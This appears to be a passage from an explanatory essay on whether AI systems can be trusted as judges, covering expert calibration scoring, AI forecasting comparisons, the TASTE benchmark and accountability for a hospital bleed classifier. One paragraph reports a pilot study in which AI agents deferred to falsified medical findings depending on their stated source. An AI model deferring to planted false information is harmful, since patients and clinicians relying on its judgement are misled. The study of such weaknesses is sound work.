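|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| C | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 30 | 0.000001 |

If their ranges are equally narrow, A gets about 90% of the weight, B about 10% and C almost none. C is badly overconfident, since C's ranges should contain 18 of the 20 true answers but contain only 8.

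In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 past studies. They used some of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check the combined estimates. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two were equally good, the probability of a result this strong would be about one in a thousand. An earlier check by Robert Clemen, on fewer studies, had found no clear advantage.

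The evidence favours scoring experts on test questions over simply averaging their estimates, but the resulting estimate can still be inaccurate. The method also relies on the test questions being similar to the real one, just as testing a model relies on test data being similar to the data it will meet in use. A hospital can draw test questions from past cases of software being used with new scanners, but a developer has no past cases of catastrophes caused by AI on which to score experts.

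### AI systems as judges

If people earn trust through their scores, an AI system might too. Forecasting is a good test because predictions can eventually be checked against events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters at the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

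Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals. It would therefore be unwise to trust an AI forecaster merely because the best ones are good.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* separately compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes its conclusion in *Not So Fast*, but admits that its own comparison with AI is small. It also argues that an AI that follows prediction markets will repeat their overreactions to the news. Its most relevant point for the hospital is that the Metaculus questions are short-term. Success on questions settled within months is limited evidence about rare failures over many years.

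Some judgements have no correct answer to score them against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher confidently preferred one proposal by at least two points out of five. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with these preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

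With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 did little better than chance, and most other models did no better than chance. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

The figure for people should also be read with caution. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, and discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements made with strong confidence, and reached 77% after Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest preferences. The test therefore leaves out most of the cases that experts find difficult. It also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5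 could not search the web, so neither may have judged as well as they could.

Models do much better when they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of AI experiments, seeing each result before choosing the next experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power. Approving a safety-critical system is more like judging proposals without seeing results, because the most important results arrive late, if at all.

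### Trusting the judge

One objection to using AI judges is that their output is itself a data science result. By Brodie's argument, someone would have to explain and interpret it before relying on it. If a second model did this, its output would need checking too, and so on without end.

But people face a similar regress, since nobody can fully explain how a radiologist recognises a bleed. The hospital trusts her largely because of her record, as reliabilists would recommend, and it could trust a model for the same reason.

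A radiologist's record and an AI judge's record can still mean different things. The radiologist has general knowledge that may help with a case unlike any she has seen, and she can ask a colleague or examine the patient. An AI judge may fail on such a case without warning, and every hospital that uses it could then make the same mistake. An AI judge can also defer to wrong information. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, a pilot study, gave AI agents false findings about medical images. How readily the agents deferred to these findings depended on the stated source.

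The judge should also make different errors from the system being judged. A second model trained on bleeds confirmed in surgery might therefore be a better check than the radiologist who labelled the classifier's training scans.

Even if a model had a perfect record, someone would still have to decide who is accountable if it fails. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends deciding before a tool is used whether the vendor, institution or clinician will answer for its failures. A patient harmed by a missed bleed is owed an explanation and perhaps compensation, and a model can't pay damages or lose a licence.

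This is a reason to name a responsible person or organisation, but they need not make every judgement themselves. A hospital already answers for the results of its blood-testing machines without having someone repeat each test by hand. Whoever is responsible needs the power to stop using the system and access to evidence about how it performs. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. A radiologist who has to sign off 9,000 cleared scans could easily become one. It would be fairer to hold the hospital's management responsible, since it chose the classifier and decided how long she would have for each scan.
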